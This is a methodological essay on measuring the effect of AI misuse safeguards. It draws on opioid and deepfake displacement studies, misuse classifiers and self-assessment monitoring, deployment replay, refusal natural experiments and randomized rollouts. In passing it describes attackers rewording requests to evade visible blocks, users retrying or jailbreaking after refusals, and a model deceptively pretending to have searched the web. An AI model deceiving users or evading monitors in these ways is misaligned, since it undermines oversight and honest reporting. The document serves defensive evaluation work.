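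The 2017 figure is the least certain of these results. It again depends on a hypothetical country without OxyContin misuse, and Powell and Pacula warn that they may be extrapolating too far. The parallel-trends assumption is also less likely to hold over seven years than over three. If traffickers brought fentanyl first to high-misuse states for reasons unrelated to the reformulation, such as existing supply routes, the estimate would wrongly include the deaths that followed in the new pill's effect. Spillovers between states would instead make the estimate too low.

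The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the evidence in September 2020. The agenda of the FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020) lists four studies that the agency had required, along with other published research. Awesome Capital's *FDA Panel* (2020) gives the outside advisers' votes:

| Did the new pill meaningfully reduce this? | Yes | No | Abstained |
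|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abuse other than by swallowing | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| Overdoses | 1 | 26 | 1 |

Only 2 of the 28 advisers thought the reformulation had reduced abuse overall. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter about medicines, the FDA's own reviewers had called the evidence on snorting and injecting "fairly compelling", mainly for people with advanced addictions, and the evidence on overall OxyContin abuse "not robust". Changes in prescribing over the same years made the effect hard to isolate.

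The FDA and the economists disagree even about whether people misused less OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues treat the fall in misuse as established, but the FDA's reviewers doubted it because their studies covered people in treatment and calls to poison centres, where the mix of drugs was changing anyway. On deaths, the votes show that the advisers were not persuaded of a benefit, not that they found harm. The Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse* reports that the FDA considered the net effect on public health unclear. The comparison of states is strong evidence that the new pill increased heroin deaths. The evidence that total deaths rose is good but rests on more assumptions, and nobody has shown that total deaths fell.

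### The law and the website

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a federal crime, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them on request. President Trump had indicated that he would sign it. On 5 May MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that an essential service provider had cut it off. The bill may have prompted the provider to act, but no one has confirmed this.

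Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and studied activity on three other forums over the 48 weeks from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. On the anonymous forum 4chan, they studied a board for sexual requests. In a sample of 1,000 posts that started a thread there, 86% asked for deepfakes, often of a girlfriend, classmate or colleague. The researchers withheld the names of the other two forums to avoid sending them visitors. Website A has a section for deepfakes, mostly of well-known people, and Website B lets users tag pornographic posts by category.

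They compared the deepfake category with other kinds of pornography on the same forum. They used synthetic control, the method used earlier to build a substitute Britain from EU countries, to find the mix of other categories that best matched the deepfake category before the House vote. The table shows the average weekly difference between each outcome and its match after the vote.

| Forum and category | Outcome | Change per week | p-value |
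|---|---|---:|---:|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The 4chan result was the most extreme of ten, so its p-value was 0.100, the lowest possible with ten results. The increase was large for a board that averaged about 10,300 posts a week over the whole period. None of the forums had the lasting decline in deepfake activity that the law's supporters would have wanted.

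### Was it displacement?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock mainly moved activity from one site to another. The timing on Website A counts against that. Posting there began to diverge from its match in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote, when MrDeepfakes was still open. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a British deadline of 16 March for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. When they moved the start of the shock back to that date, the estimated rise in posts was 763 a week and stood out even more clearly from the earlier pattern. This confirms that something changed in March, but doesn't show that the law or the closure caused it.

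The increase is also too large to be explained by MrDeepfakes' activity simply moving to other sites. MrDeepfakes had recorded 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that many per week. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier in its final months, and its posts may have contained more material than a typical post elsewhere. Even so, most of the extra activity probably came from people who had not been posting on MrDeepfakes, or who posted far more than before.

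Deepfake posts could have outgrown the comparison categories in 2025 without any law or closure, because better AI tools make deepfakes easier to produce but do little for most of the other categories. On Website B, the clearest increase was in a recently introduced tag for AI-generated material, which also covers invented people. The tag for images altered to look like someone else showed no significant change. The researchers acknowledge that users may also have changed how they labelled their posts.

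The 4chan data are harder to interpret because the site was down from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. The comparison boards went down too, which reduces the problem, but people with unanswered requests may have returned faster than people who were browsing.

The design also cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure. Suppose the law deterred 300 posts a week on Website A and the closure sent 1,000 there. Website A would gain 700 posts a week, and the law would look ineffective or harmful even though it had deterred posts. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a place or period in which only one of the events had happened, and the week between them is too short.

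Displacement is still a reasonable suspicion, because it has happened before in the same community. In February 2018, Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). Many members moved to MrDeepfakes, which opened within about a week of the ban.

### A formula for net harm

A company that wants to know whether its safeguard did any good overall has to subtract what moved elsewhere:

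**net harm prevented = acts prevented on the product − (acts displaced × their relative harm)**

Relative harm is the harm of a displaced act divided by the harm of an act on the original product. It is below 1 if the displaced act does less damage and above 1 if it does more. Suppose a safeguard stops 1,000 acts of misuse, but 600 of them move to another service, where the relative harm is 0.8. The net gain is equivalent to preventing 1,000 − (600 × 0.8) = 520 acts on the original product, though the company's own records would show a reduction of 1,000.

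The next table keeps the 1,000 prevented acts and varies the rest.

| Acts displaced | Relative harm 0.5 | Relative harm 0.8 | Relative harm 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 900 | 840 | 600 |
| 600 | 700 | 520 | −200 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 200 | −1,000 |

In the right-hand column, a safeguard can do harm even if it prevents 400 of the 1,000 acts from happening anywhere. Reformulated OxyContin may belong in that column. Many people stopped misusing OxyContin, but a street drug of unknown strength is more likely to kill, so harm to the minority who switched to one could cancel the benefit for everyone else.

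Displaced acts should include any extra misuse that the safeguard caused elsewhere, whoever commits it, so they can outnumber the acts prevented. If refused users gather on a forum, write guides to an unrestricted model and attract newcomers, the newcomers' misuse belongs in the formula too, like the deaths of cocaine users who had never taken OxyContin.

Relative harm can vary within a single kind of misuse. Someone who moves from Grok's public replies to its private app may do less damage, while someone who moves to Website A may do more, because that site does not appear to remove images on request.

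### Where the second term could come from

A provider with a good comparison group can estimate the first term from its logs, but not the second, because an account that goes inactive after a refusal looks the same whether its owner gave up, hired a person to do the job or downloaded a model to run at home. A model run at home may leave no log with any company.

Other providers could look for the missing users. If several providers counted the same kind of misuse by country and week, a rise at one after another launched a safeguard would suggest displacement. They could do this without exchanging users' names. But the counts would miss misuse of privately run models, which may attract the most determined offenders.

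Public forums cover some of that gap, as the deepfake study shows, but they record what people post and request rather than everything they make. The map of deepfake technology by Ding and colleagues includes search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors, whose records might also show demand moving from one tool to another. Payments to "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photos, would be a better sign of use than searches, but would leave out free tools.

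Asking users whether they switched is cruder but more direct. In one survey of people in addiction treatment, which Alpert and colleagues cite, 33% said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those, or about 23% of all respondents, had switched to heroin. People in treatment aren't typical of everyone who misused OxyContin, and scammers or harassers have less reason than patients to answer honestly.

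Measuring relative harm requires evidence about victims, such as hotline reports, police records or losses reported to banks. These records usually include a date and a place but not the account used to cause the harm, so they are easier to combine with a rollout by country than with one by account. In a rollout by account, displaced harm would be mixed with all other harm in the national figures.

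If the company can't get any of these data, it can still publish how much displacement would cancel the benefit of its safeguard. If the safeguard prevents 1,000 acts and displaced acts have a relative harm of 0.8, the break-even point is 1,250 displaced acts, which would require new offenders or more misuse by the old ones. With a relative harm of 2, the break-even point is 500.

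## Counting misuse in deployment logs

Estimating how much harm a safeguard prevented starts with counting misuse on the company's own product. The count comes from deployment logs, which record accounts, requests, responses and enforcement actions. Companies can't have people read millions of conversations, so they use AI models to flag the ones that look harmful. Those models' errors can hide a real fall in misuse or make it look as if misuse fell when it didn't. Three methods from 2026 approach this problem differently. In the first, the model rates its own conversations. The second replays old conversations with a new model. The third uses the fact that a model may refuse a request one day and answer it the next.

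### Claude rates its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a technique that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and it includes a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation. It adds less than 2% to the computing needed, while some separate classifiers take up nearly a quarter of a system's capacity, according to a Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

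On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also an AI model and can make mistakes. If it found only 80% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment found none of the rest, self-assessment would catch just 62% of the total. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment flagged would also count as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so some of its apparent false positives may be correct.

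A flag can also correctly identify dangerous content from someone who isn't misusing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which a Claude model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. An analyst who only counted flags would have reported more than a thousand dangerous conversations, though customers are a different population.

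### Misuse halves and the flags barely move

Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and that self-assessment's published figures are its true error rates. Then a safeguard halves the number of harmful conversations:

| Conversations | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmful and flagged (78%) | 780 | 390 |
| Harmless but flagged (1%) | 9,990 | 9,995 |
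| **All flags** | **10,770** | **10,385** |

Flags fall by only 3.6%. Harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones that a 1% error rate on them produces over 90% of the flags.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they screen a population for a rare disease with an imperfect test. Their standard solution is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Let π be the true share of harmful conversations, q the share flagged, s the sensitivity (the share of harmful conversations that get a flag) and f the false-positive rate. The flags are a mixture of correct and false ones:

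q = sπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the correction:

**π = (q − f) / (s − f)**

For the first month, the formula gives (0.01077 − 0.01) / (0.78 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 1,000 harmful conversations in a million. For the second, it gives (0.010385 − 0.01) / 0.77 = 0.0005, or 500 in a million, which recovers the halving exactly.

The calculation gives the right count only because the example uses the right error rates. If the false-positive rate were really 0.9%, the first month would have 9,771 flags, and an analyst who assumed 1% would estimate minus 297 harmful conversations. If it were really 1.1%, the estimate would be 2,297. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate therefore shifts the estimate by more than the true number of harmful conversations, and few companies will know the rate that precisely.

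A comparison group helps. If the classifier makes the same errors in both groups, the false positives cancel when the analyst subtracts one flag rate from the other:

difference in flag rates = (s − f) × difference in true rates

In the example, dividing the difference of 385 flags by 0.77 gives 500, and an error of a tenth of a point in f hardly changes the result. Wrong location labels shrink the difference in the same way. The cancellation works for differences but not for percentages, so a company that reports "flags fell by 3.6%" badly understates its safeguard's effect.

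A stricter threshold can help too. Suppose the classifier flagged only 60% of harmful conversations but just one in 10,000 harmless ones. Flags would then fall from 700 to 400, or 43%. An analyst measuring a change in something rare should usually prefer this stricter setting, though a security team might prefer the looser one because it misses fewer offenders.

### When the safeguard changes what gets flagged

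The cancellation fails if the safeguard changes the classifier's error rates. If misuse among treated accounts halves but their false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.05%, their flags rise from 10,770 to 10,885. A successful safeguard then looks harmful, and adding more accounts won't correct this bias.

Early refusals can cause the opposite error. A scammer might chat about loneliness and trust for ten messages before asking for a script that gets a victim to send money. If a new safeguard makes the model refuse at the third message, and the scammer leaves, the log contains only a short, ambiguous exchange. Suppose the classifier catches 78% of full conversations but only 39% of the shortened ones. Flags on 1,000 attempts would fall from 780 to 390, the same figures as in the table, though just as many people tried. The safeguard may still have stopped the scripts, but the company would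 be wrong to say that it had discouraged scammers from trying. Refusals could also bias the count upward, because a refusal in the transcript may prompt the classifier to flag the conversation.

Better detection produces more flags from the same behaviour. With self-assessment, this can happen whenever customers change models, because the model that had the conversation also judges it. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic tested models of four sizes, which caught from about 16% of violations (the smallest) to 96% (the largest) at the same 1% false-positive rate. If all customers moved from the smallest model to the largest, there would be about six times as many correct flags without any change in misuse. This effect matters most when a safeguard arrives with a new model, as preserved thinking did with Fable 5.1.

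Banned users no longer appear in the logs, so a ban can lower the violation count even if the safeguard has no effect. 凤凰网 describes one API customer whose account produced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US clearing house for such cases. Suppose two groups of accounts each had 50,000 other violations a month, and this customer was in the treated group. Banning the customer would cut that group's total from about 150,000 to 50,000, regardless of the safeguard's effect. Counting offending accounts instead of violations would prevent one customer from deciding the result.

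### Measuring both groups the same way

The first remedy, also needed in the preserved thinking case, is to use the same detector throughout. Running this frozen classifier on a random sample of stored conversations from each group and period keeps the cost down. The security team can still use self-assessment, but its flags are not comparable across models unless someone has measured each model's errors.

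The frozen classifier should also run in the background, where users cannot see it, as Anthropic's self-assessment does. 凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block attacks in real time would cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which wording triggered a block and try another. A silent classifier gives offenders less to learn from, though they may still work out that it exists if its flags lead to bans.

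Freezing the classifier does not solve the problem of shortened conversations, so people also need to read random samples from each group. In the earlier table, reviewers would confirm about 7.2% of flags before the safeguard and 3.8% after it, which reveals the fall that the totals hide. They also need to read some conversations without a flag, where the 220 missed cases are spread among nearly a million. Sampling more heavily from those that almost got a flag, and then weighting the results to match the full log, would find more of them. The analyst can then estimate each group's total directly:

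harmful conversations = flags × share confirmed + unflagged conversations × share found harmful

Reviewers should not know which group a conversation came from. Refusals can reveal the group, so reviewers should see only the user's messages when judging attempts at misuse.

The rule of keeping accounts in their original groups also applies to banned accounts and any replacements the company can link to them.

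These methods will miss some misuse. Anthropic gives the example of click farms, which are visible only across many interactions that look harmless one by one. Its monitoring system therefore summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. Reviewers who read single conversations would miss such cases, so they should also see a sample of whole accounts.

The company may also have no conversations to read, because some business customers don't allow it to keep any. In *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Kovacs (2026) reports on a system that flags misuse by these customers while their data stays in their own cloud. The system has been in public beta since November. As customers adopt it, recorded misuse could rise simply because Anthropic can detect more of it. It is safest to report misuse by these customers separately, grouping them by the arrangement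 they had before the rollout.

### Cases without a denominator

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), like OpenAI's report on malicious uses, consists of case studies. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Because it chose cases this way, the report's 37 pages on cyber operations and four on scams and fraud don't show how common each is.

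Even a complete list of the operations a company disrupted would reflect both how much misuse occurred and how much of it the company detected. Suppose offenders run 100 operations in one year and the company finds 30, then they run 80 the next year and it finds 60. The number of published cases would double even though misuse fell by a fifth.

The same caution applies to larger collections. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found these accounts, so the sample is enough to describe how detected offenders work, but it leaves out those who evaded detection. Anthropic then used the results to update its classifiers, so next year's banned accounts will be selected differently.

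The September report also says that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and points to their stronger safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers might also have found the older models good enough, or their activity on the newer ones might have gone unnoticed. To tell these explanations apart, a reader would need the number of attempts on each model and some evidence that the models had similar users.

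Case studies are much better at showing what a log analysis could get wrong. In one case, criminals stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their misuse appears in the logs under an honest customer's account, with an ordinary history and valid payment details. If the AI provider had assigned a safeguard by account, the thieves would have been in the same group as their victim, and could have changed groups by using another stolen key.

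### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Self-assessment measures misuse after it happens. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI have tried to predict a new model's behaviour before its release. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, stripped of names and account details. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and have the new model write the next response. An AI grader with fixed instructions labels the responses, and the share it labels as harmful is the forecast. After the release, the researchers check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations.

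The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses. The last row is the rate of a form of deception in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
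| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for violent wrongdoing was exact, but the one for harassment was in the wrong direction and the one for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which they expect they can fix.

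When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, did so in 7 (54%). Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly too, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

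These rates also suggest that the assumption of one harmful conversation in 1,000 was too high. If the share were 15.9 per 100,000, as for violent wrongdoing, halving it would reduce the flags from self-assessment by only 0.6%. But the OpenAI figures count harmful responses, and attempts are presumably more common.

A company could use the same method to test a safeguard, by replaying one set of requests with and without it. This would be more realistic than a laboratory test because the requests come from real users. But the requests are still fixed, while a real user's next message depends on the last answer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a single response may miss this adaptation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments, but those forecasts were about how models treat users in general, few of whom are trying to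 defeat a safeguard.

Combining replay with a staggered rollout could measure how many blocked responses users recover by changing what they do, which neither method could measure alone. Suppose accounts without a safeguard get 100 harmful responses per 100,000, and replaying their requests with the safeguard gives 40. If accounts assigned to the safeguard by lottery get 65, and the replay is accurate, users have recovered 25 of the 60 blocked responses. The sample would have to include the people who misuse the model, though. OpenAI's sample left out business and API traffic, temporary chats and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models, and a careful fraudster might well be in one of those groups.

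The study gives another reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's lifetime than between successive models, partly because OpenAI made adjustments along the way.

### Refusals by chance

Models choose their words partly at random, so two people who send the same request can get different answers. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) uses this as a natural experiment to measure whether a refusal makes people stop talking to a chatbot. In one example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo began with the same request for an episode of a children's series in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once.

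Let T be 1 if the model refuses the user's first message and 0 if it does not. Let Y(1) and Y(0) record whether the user would send another message after a refusal and after an answer. The target is the average effect on the conversations that met a refusal:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Kireyev estimates how a refusal affects whether the user continues by comparing refused prompts with very similar ones that the model answered. Similarity depends on a numerical summary of the text and a score for how risky it is. A second set of models predicts how likely each risky prompt was to be refused and how likely the user was to continue, so the estimate can use the whole sample, not just close matches.

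The adjustment matters because people who send risky requests are less likely to continue whether or not the model refuses. For Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points and not statistically significant.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Four of the models appear in two samples, which makes 19 model-sample pairs, and 13 of those had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

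In one of those six, a sample of risky conversations with GPT-3.5, refusals seemed to make people 8 percentage points more likely to continue. This effect is not statistically significant after accounting for repeat users, with a confidence interval from −6 to +22 points. It would be significant if the 29,936 conversations were independent, but they came from 10,130 users, some of whom returned many times. The follow-up messages are more informative. Of these, 41% were empty, which simply makes the model try again, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the request.

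Across the 13 combinations, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried the request and a further 20% used jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5% that did so after an answer. Continued conversation is therefore a poor measure of whether a refused user has given up. Silence is also a poor measure, because someone who pastes the same request into a new chat counts as having left. An analyst studying misuse would replace Kireyev's outcome with one that follows the account, such as whether it makes another prohibited request within a week.

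### The assumption behind RAW

RAW assumes that refusals are random once the analyst accounts for the wording and risk score. Formally, {Y(0), Y(1)} must be independent of T given X, where X contains the text summary and the score, and every prompt must have some chance of being refused and some chance of not being refused. This assumption is very plausible for exact copies sent to the same model with the same settings. It is less secure for prompts that are only similar, because the model may have reacted to a phrase the summary missed, such as the marker of a known jailbreak, and people who use that phrase may also be more persistent. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden difference would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. In the other seven, a smaller difference could overturn it or there are too few informative pairs to tell.

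An AI judge labels the refusals, so labelling errors matter here as well. Random errors shrink the estimate towards zero. Errors related to the outcome could reverse it, for example if the judge often labelled partial answers as refusals and users who got partial answers were especially likely to leave. Kireyev repeated the analysis with a second judge, which agreed with the first on 89% of responses. The effects for the three GPT-4 versions remained significant, but some of the smaller effects did not.

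In a rollout by random hash, the analyst does not need to assume that similar wording makes people comparable, because the company knows how it assigned each account and can check. The two methods also estimate different things. RAW measures how people react to one refusal from a model that might have answered, so trying again is sensible. A safeguard that refuses every time gives people a reason to stop, move to another service or look for a bypass, and they may take weeks to decide. A rollout can capture those reactions if the comparison group lasts long enough, though users who switch accounts can contaminate it. Users cannot switch into an untreated group with RAW, because chance decides each answer separately.

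RAW's great advantage is that it needs no new experiment, so outsiders can use it on public logs and a company can use it on a model it has already retired. A company could make the central assumption more credible by running each prompt through the model 100 times and recording how often it refuses, instead of estimating the probability of refusal from similar prompts.

But the method has nothing to compare when a model always refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, many of them so predictably that Kireyev could not get a precise estimate. A good safeguard should refuse serious misuse at least that predictably, so RAW will work better on borderline requests than on serious misuse.

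## A misuse classifier released in random order

In most of the AI cases above, the trouble began with how the company decided who got the safeguard first. A company can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the order at random. Suppose a hypothetical provider with 2.1 million accounts plans to release a new classifier, which blocks requests for help with fraud, in four weekly waves. All figures for this provider are invented.

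### Setting up the lottery

The provider first uses payment details, devices and patterns of requests to link accounts that probably belong to the same person or organisation. Every account in a linked group gets the classifier on the same day, so offenders can't avoid it by switching to another of their accounts. They can still do so if the provider links too few accounts. Linking too many, for example by treating everyone on a university network as one person, leaves fewer separate groups to compare.

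Next, the provider combines each group's identifier with a secret key and runs the result through a hash function, which returns a number from 0 to 999. The number decides the wave:

| Wave | Hash numbers | Accounts (about) | Gets the classifier in | Total share covered |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0–99 | 210,000 | Week 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 100–499 | 840,000 | Week 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 500–899 | 840,000 | Week 3 | 90% |
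| 4 | 900–999 | 210,000 | Week 4 | 100% |

Keeping the key secret prevents users and most employees from working out who will get the classifier last. The key should also be new. A key from an earlier experiment would group the same accounts together again, and any lasting effect of that experiment would look like an effect of the classifier. The provider can publish a digital fingerprint of the key before the launch and the key itself after the study, so that outsiders can confirm it did not swap keys after seeing the results.

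Accounts opened after the draw get the classifier immediately. Otherwise a refused user could keep signing up until one of the new accounts landed in a late wave. This rule means the study can't measure the classifier's effect on new customers, but it removes the easiest way for misuse to shift to accounts without the classifier.

Before week 1, the provider also writes down the outcome it will measure and the analysis it will run. The main outcome is the share of accounts with at least one request for help with fraud in a week, whether or not the model answers. The main test compares waves 1 and 2 with waves 3 and 4 in week 2, when half the accounts have the classifier. Without a written plan, an analyst could try ten unrelated outcomes and report the best one. Even if the classifier did nothing, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten was significant at the 5% level.

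Finally, the provider logs when each account actually gets the classifier. Some people will be using an old version of the app, and some business customers will have negotiated a delay. The analysis still compares accounts by assigned wave, so these gaps make the measured effect smaller. If only 90% of the accounts due for coverage have it, a fall from 10 misusing accounts per 10,000 to 8 is measured as a fall to 8.2, and the provider needs about a quarter more accounts to detect it.

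### Two silent weeks

Before wave 1, the provider runs the classifier on every account for two weeks without blocking anything. Reviewers read a sample of the requests it would have blocked and estimate how many were legitimate. Engineers measure how much computing power the classifier needs. The provider can also check that the four waves start with similar rates of misuse, and measure how similar linked accounts are, which it needs for the sample-size calculation.

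A silent run cannot show whether the classifier reduces misuse, because nobody can react to a block that doesn't happen.

A separate detector that stays frozen and hidden, with human checks on its errors, is a safer measure of misuse after the launch than the classifier's own alarms. Even if the provider left the classifier running silently in the waiting accounts, comparing its alarms in the two groups would be misleading. Offenders who meet the block learn which wordings trigger it and stop using them, while those in the waiting accounts have no reason to change. Alarms would fall in the treated group even if just as many people were asking for help with fraud.

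Silent running also obliges the provider to send the most serious cases to its investigators, under the same rule in every wave. It can't ignore a flagged account that is emptying pensioners' savings just because the account is in wave 4.

### How many accounts it takes

Let p₁ be the share of accounts that misuse the model without the classifier and p₂ the share with it. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of this size four times in five, the number of accounts needed in each group is:

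n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 10 to 8 misusing accounts per 10,000 requires about 353,000 accounts in each group (n). Most of those accounts are innocent, so the test depends on about 353 misusing accounts in one group and 282 in the other.

This formula treats accounts as independent, but linked accounts tend to behave alike. If each linked group has m accounts and the correlation between accounts in the same group is ρ, the provider has to multiply n by the design effect:

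design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 accounts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the provider needs about 1.02 million accounts on each side. Its 2.1 million accounts are just enough. The requirement depends heavily on the correlation, which is hard to guess. At a correlation of 0.02, the provider would need 487,000 accounts on each side, and at 0.3 it would need 2.4 million.

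Real groups also vary in size. Most customers have one account, and a few fraud networks have thousands. If the average is still 20 but the standard deviation is 40, the design effect rises to 10.9.

| Fall to detect | Linked accounts | Accounts needed in each group |
|---|---|---:|
| 10 to 8 per 10,000 | None | 353,000 |
| 10 to 8 per 10,000 | Groups of 20, correlation 0.1 | 1.02 million |
| 10 to 8 per 10,000 | Groups averaging 20, very uneven | 3.8 million |
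| 10 to 8 per million | None | 35.3 million |
| 10 to 8 per billion | None | 35 billion |

A single large network of fraudulent accounts can determine the study's result. Half of the provider's accounts would normally include about 1,050 misusing accounts a week. A network of 20,000, the size of one that Anthropic has described, would outnumber them nineteen to one, and the result would depend on which wave the hash assigned it to. The provider should ban any such network it already knows about. The plan could specify that each network discovered later counts once, however many accounts it has.

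The last two rows of the table cover rarer misuse. At a hundredth of the original rate, the provider needs a hundred times as many accounts to detect the same proportional fall. At 10 per billion, it would need several times as many accounts as there are people on Earth.

Even a perfect safeguard against catastrophic misuse would be almost impossible to test this way. Suppose half of all accounts have it and every catastrophe happens in the other half. After five catastrophes, the p-value would be 2 × (½)⁵ ≈ 0.06, so the result would not be significant at the 5% level until the sixth.

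For such misuse, the provider could study a more common precursor, such as requests for restricted laboratory methods. But a classifier that discourages curious students may not stop a trained biologist who words every question carefully. A fall in these requests is evidence of a lower risk of catastrophe only if the classifier also works on the few people who could cause one, and the rollout can't test that. Attacks by expert testers test this more directly, though they don't show how often people would attempt such misuse.

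### Small waves at each end

The provider's schedule of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% follows a pattern from *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2019). They looked for the start dates that give the most precise estimates of both immediate and delayed effects. Their near-optimal solution starts treating few units at first, many in the middle and few at the end, and repeats this pattern within each stratum, a set of units with similar characteristics. The provider could therefore draw lots separately among business customers, paying individuals and free users, so that no wave gets too many of one kind.

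A small first wave also limits the harm from a faulty classifier, which would block honest users in only a tenth of the accounts. The small last wave is a drawback in week 3, when it is the only group still without the classifier. Comparing 90% of the accounts with the other 10% requires about three times as many accounts in total as an even split.

Xiong and colleagues assume no interference. Where interference is possible, they suggest using larger units, such as cities instead of drivers for a ride-hailing app. Linking each person's accounts applies the same idea, but it can't stop an offender from borrowing a stranger's account.

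### A gap that grows with the rollout

From week 1 to week 3, every account in wave 1 has the classifier and no account in wave 4 does, so only the other waves change. If accounts don't affect one another and the classifier's effect is steady, the gap between waves 1 and 4 should stay about the same.

Now suppose that 10 accounts per 10,000 would attempt fraud in any week without the classifier. Wherever it applies, the classifier stops 2 of them, but one of those 2 offenders carries on through a borrowed account that is still waiting. The figures are misusing accounts per 10,000:

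| Week | Share covered | With classifier | Waiting | Gap | All accounts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 8 | 10.1 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 50% | 8 | 11 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 90% | 8 | 19 | 11 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 100% | 8 | – | – | 8 |

The gap widens because a growing number of displaced offenders move into a shrinking number of waiting accounts. A provider that looked only at week 1 could easily miss the change from 2.1 to 3, because the gap has a standard error of between 1.5 and 2, given 210,000 accounts in each of the two waves and the clustering assumed earlier. The later jump to 11 would be much harder to miss.

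LinkedIn has seen the opposite pattern. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature that gave advertisers better information about some of the site's members. When few members had the feature, advertisers found them easier to target and showed them more adverts than other members. As more members got it, they competed for roughly the same advertising budget, and the gap shrank.

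Han and colleagues base a test on this observation. The analyst pairs each account that had the feature in two successive stages with a similar account that had it in neither, and records the difference between the two at each stage. A computer then randomly swaps the stages within pairs many times. The p-value is essentially the share of shuffles in which the average difference changes at least as much between stages as it did in the real data. LinkedIn runs the test when a feature has reached 25% of users, before the main measurement at 50%.

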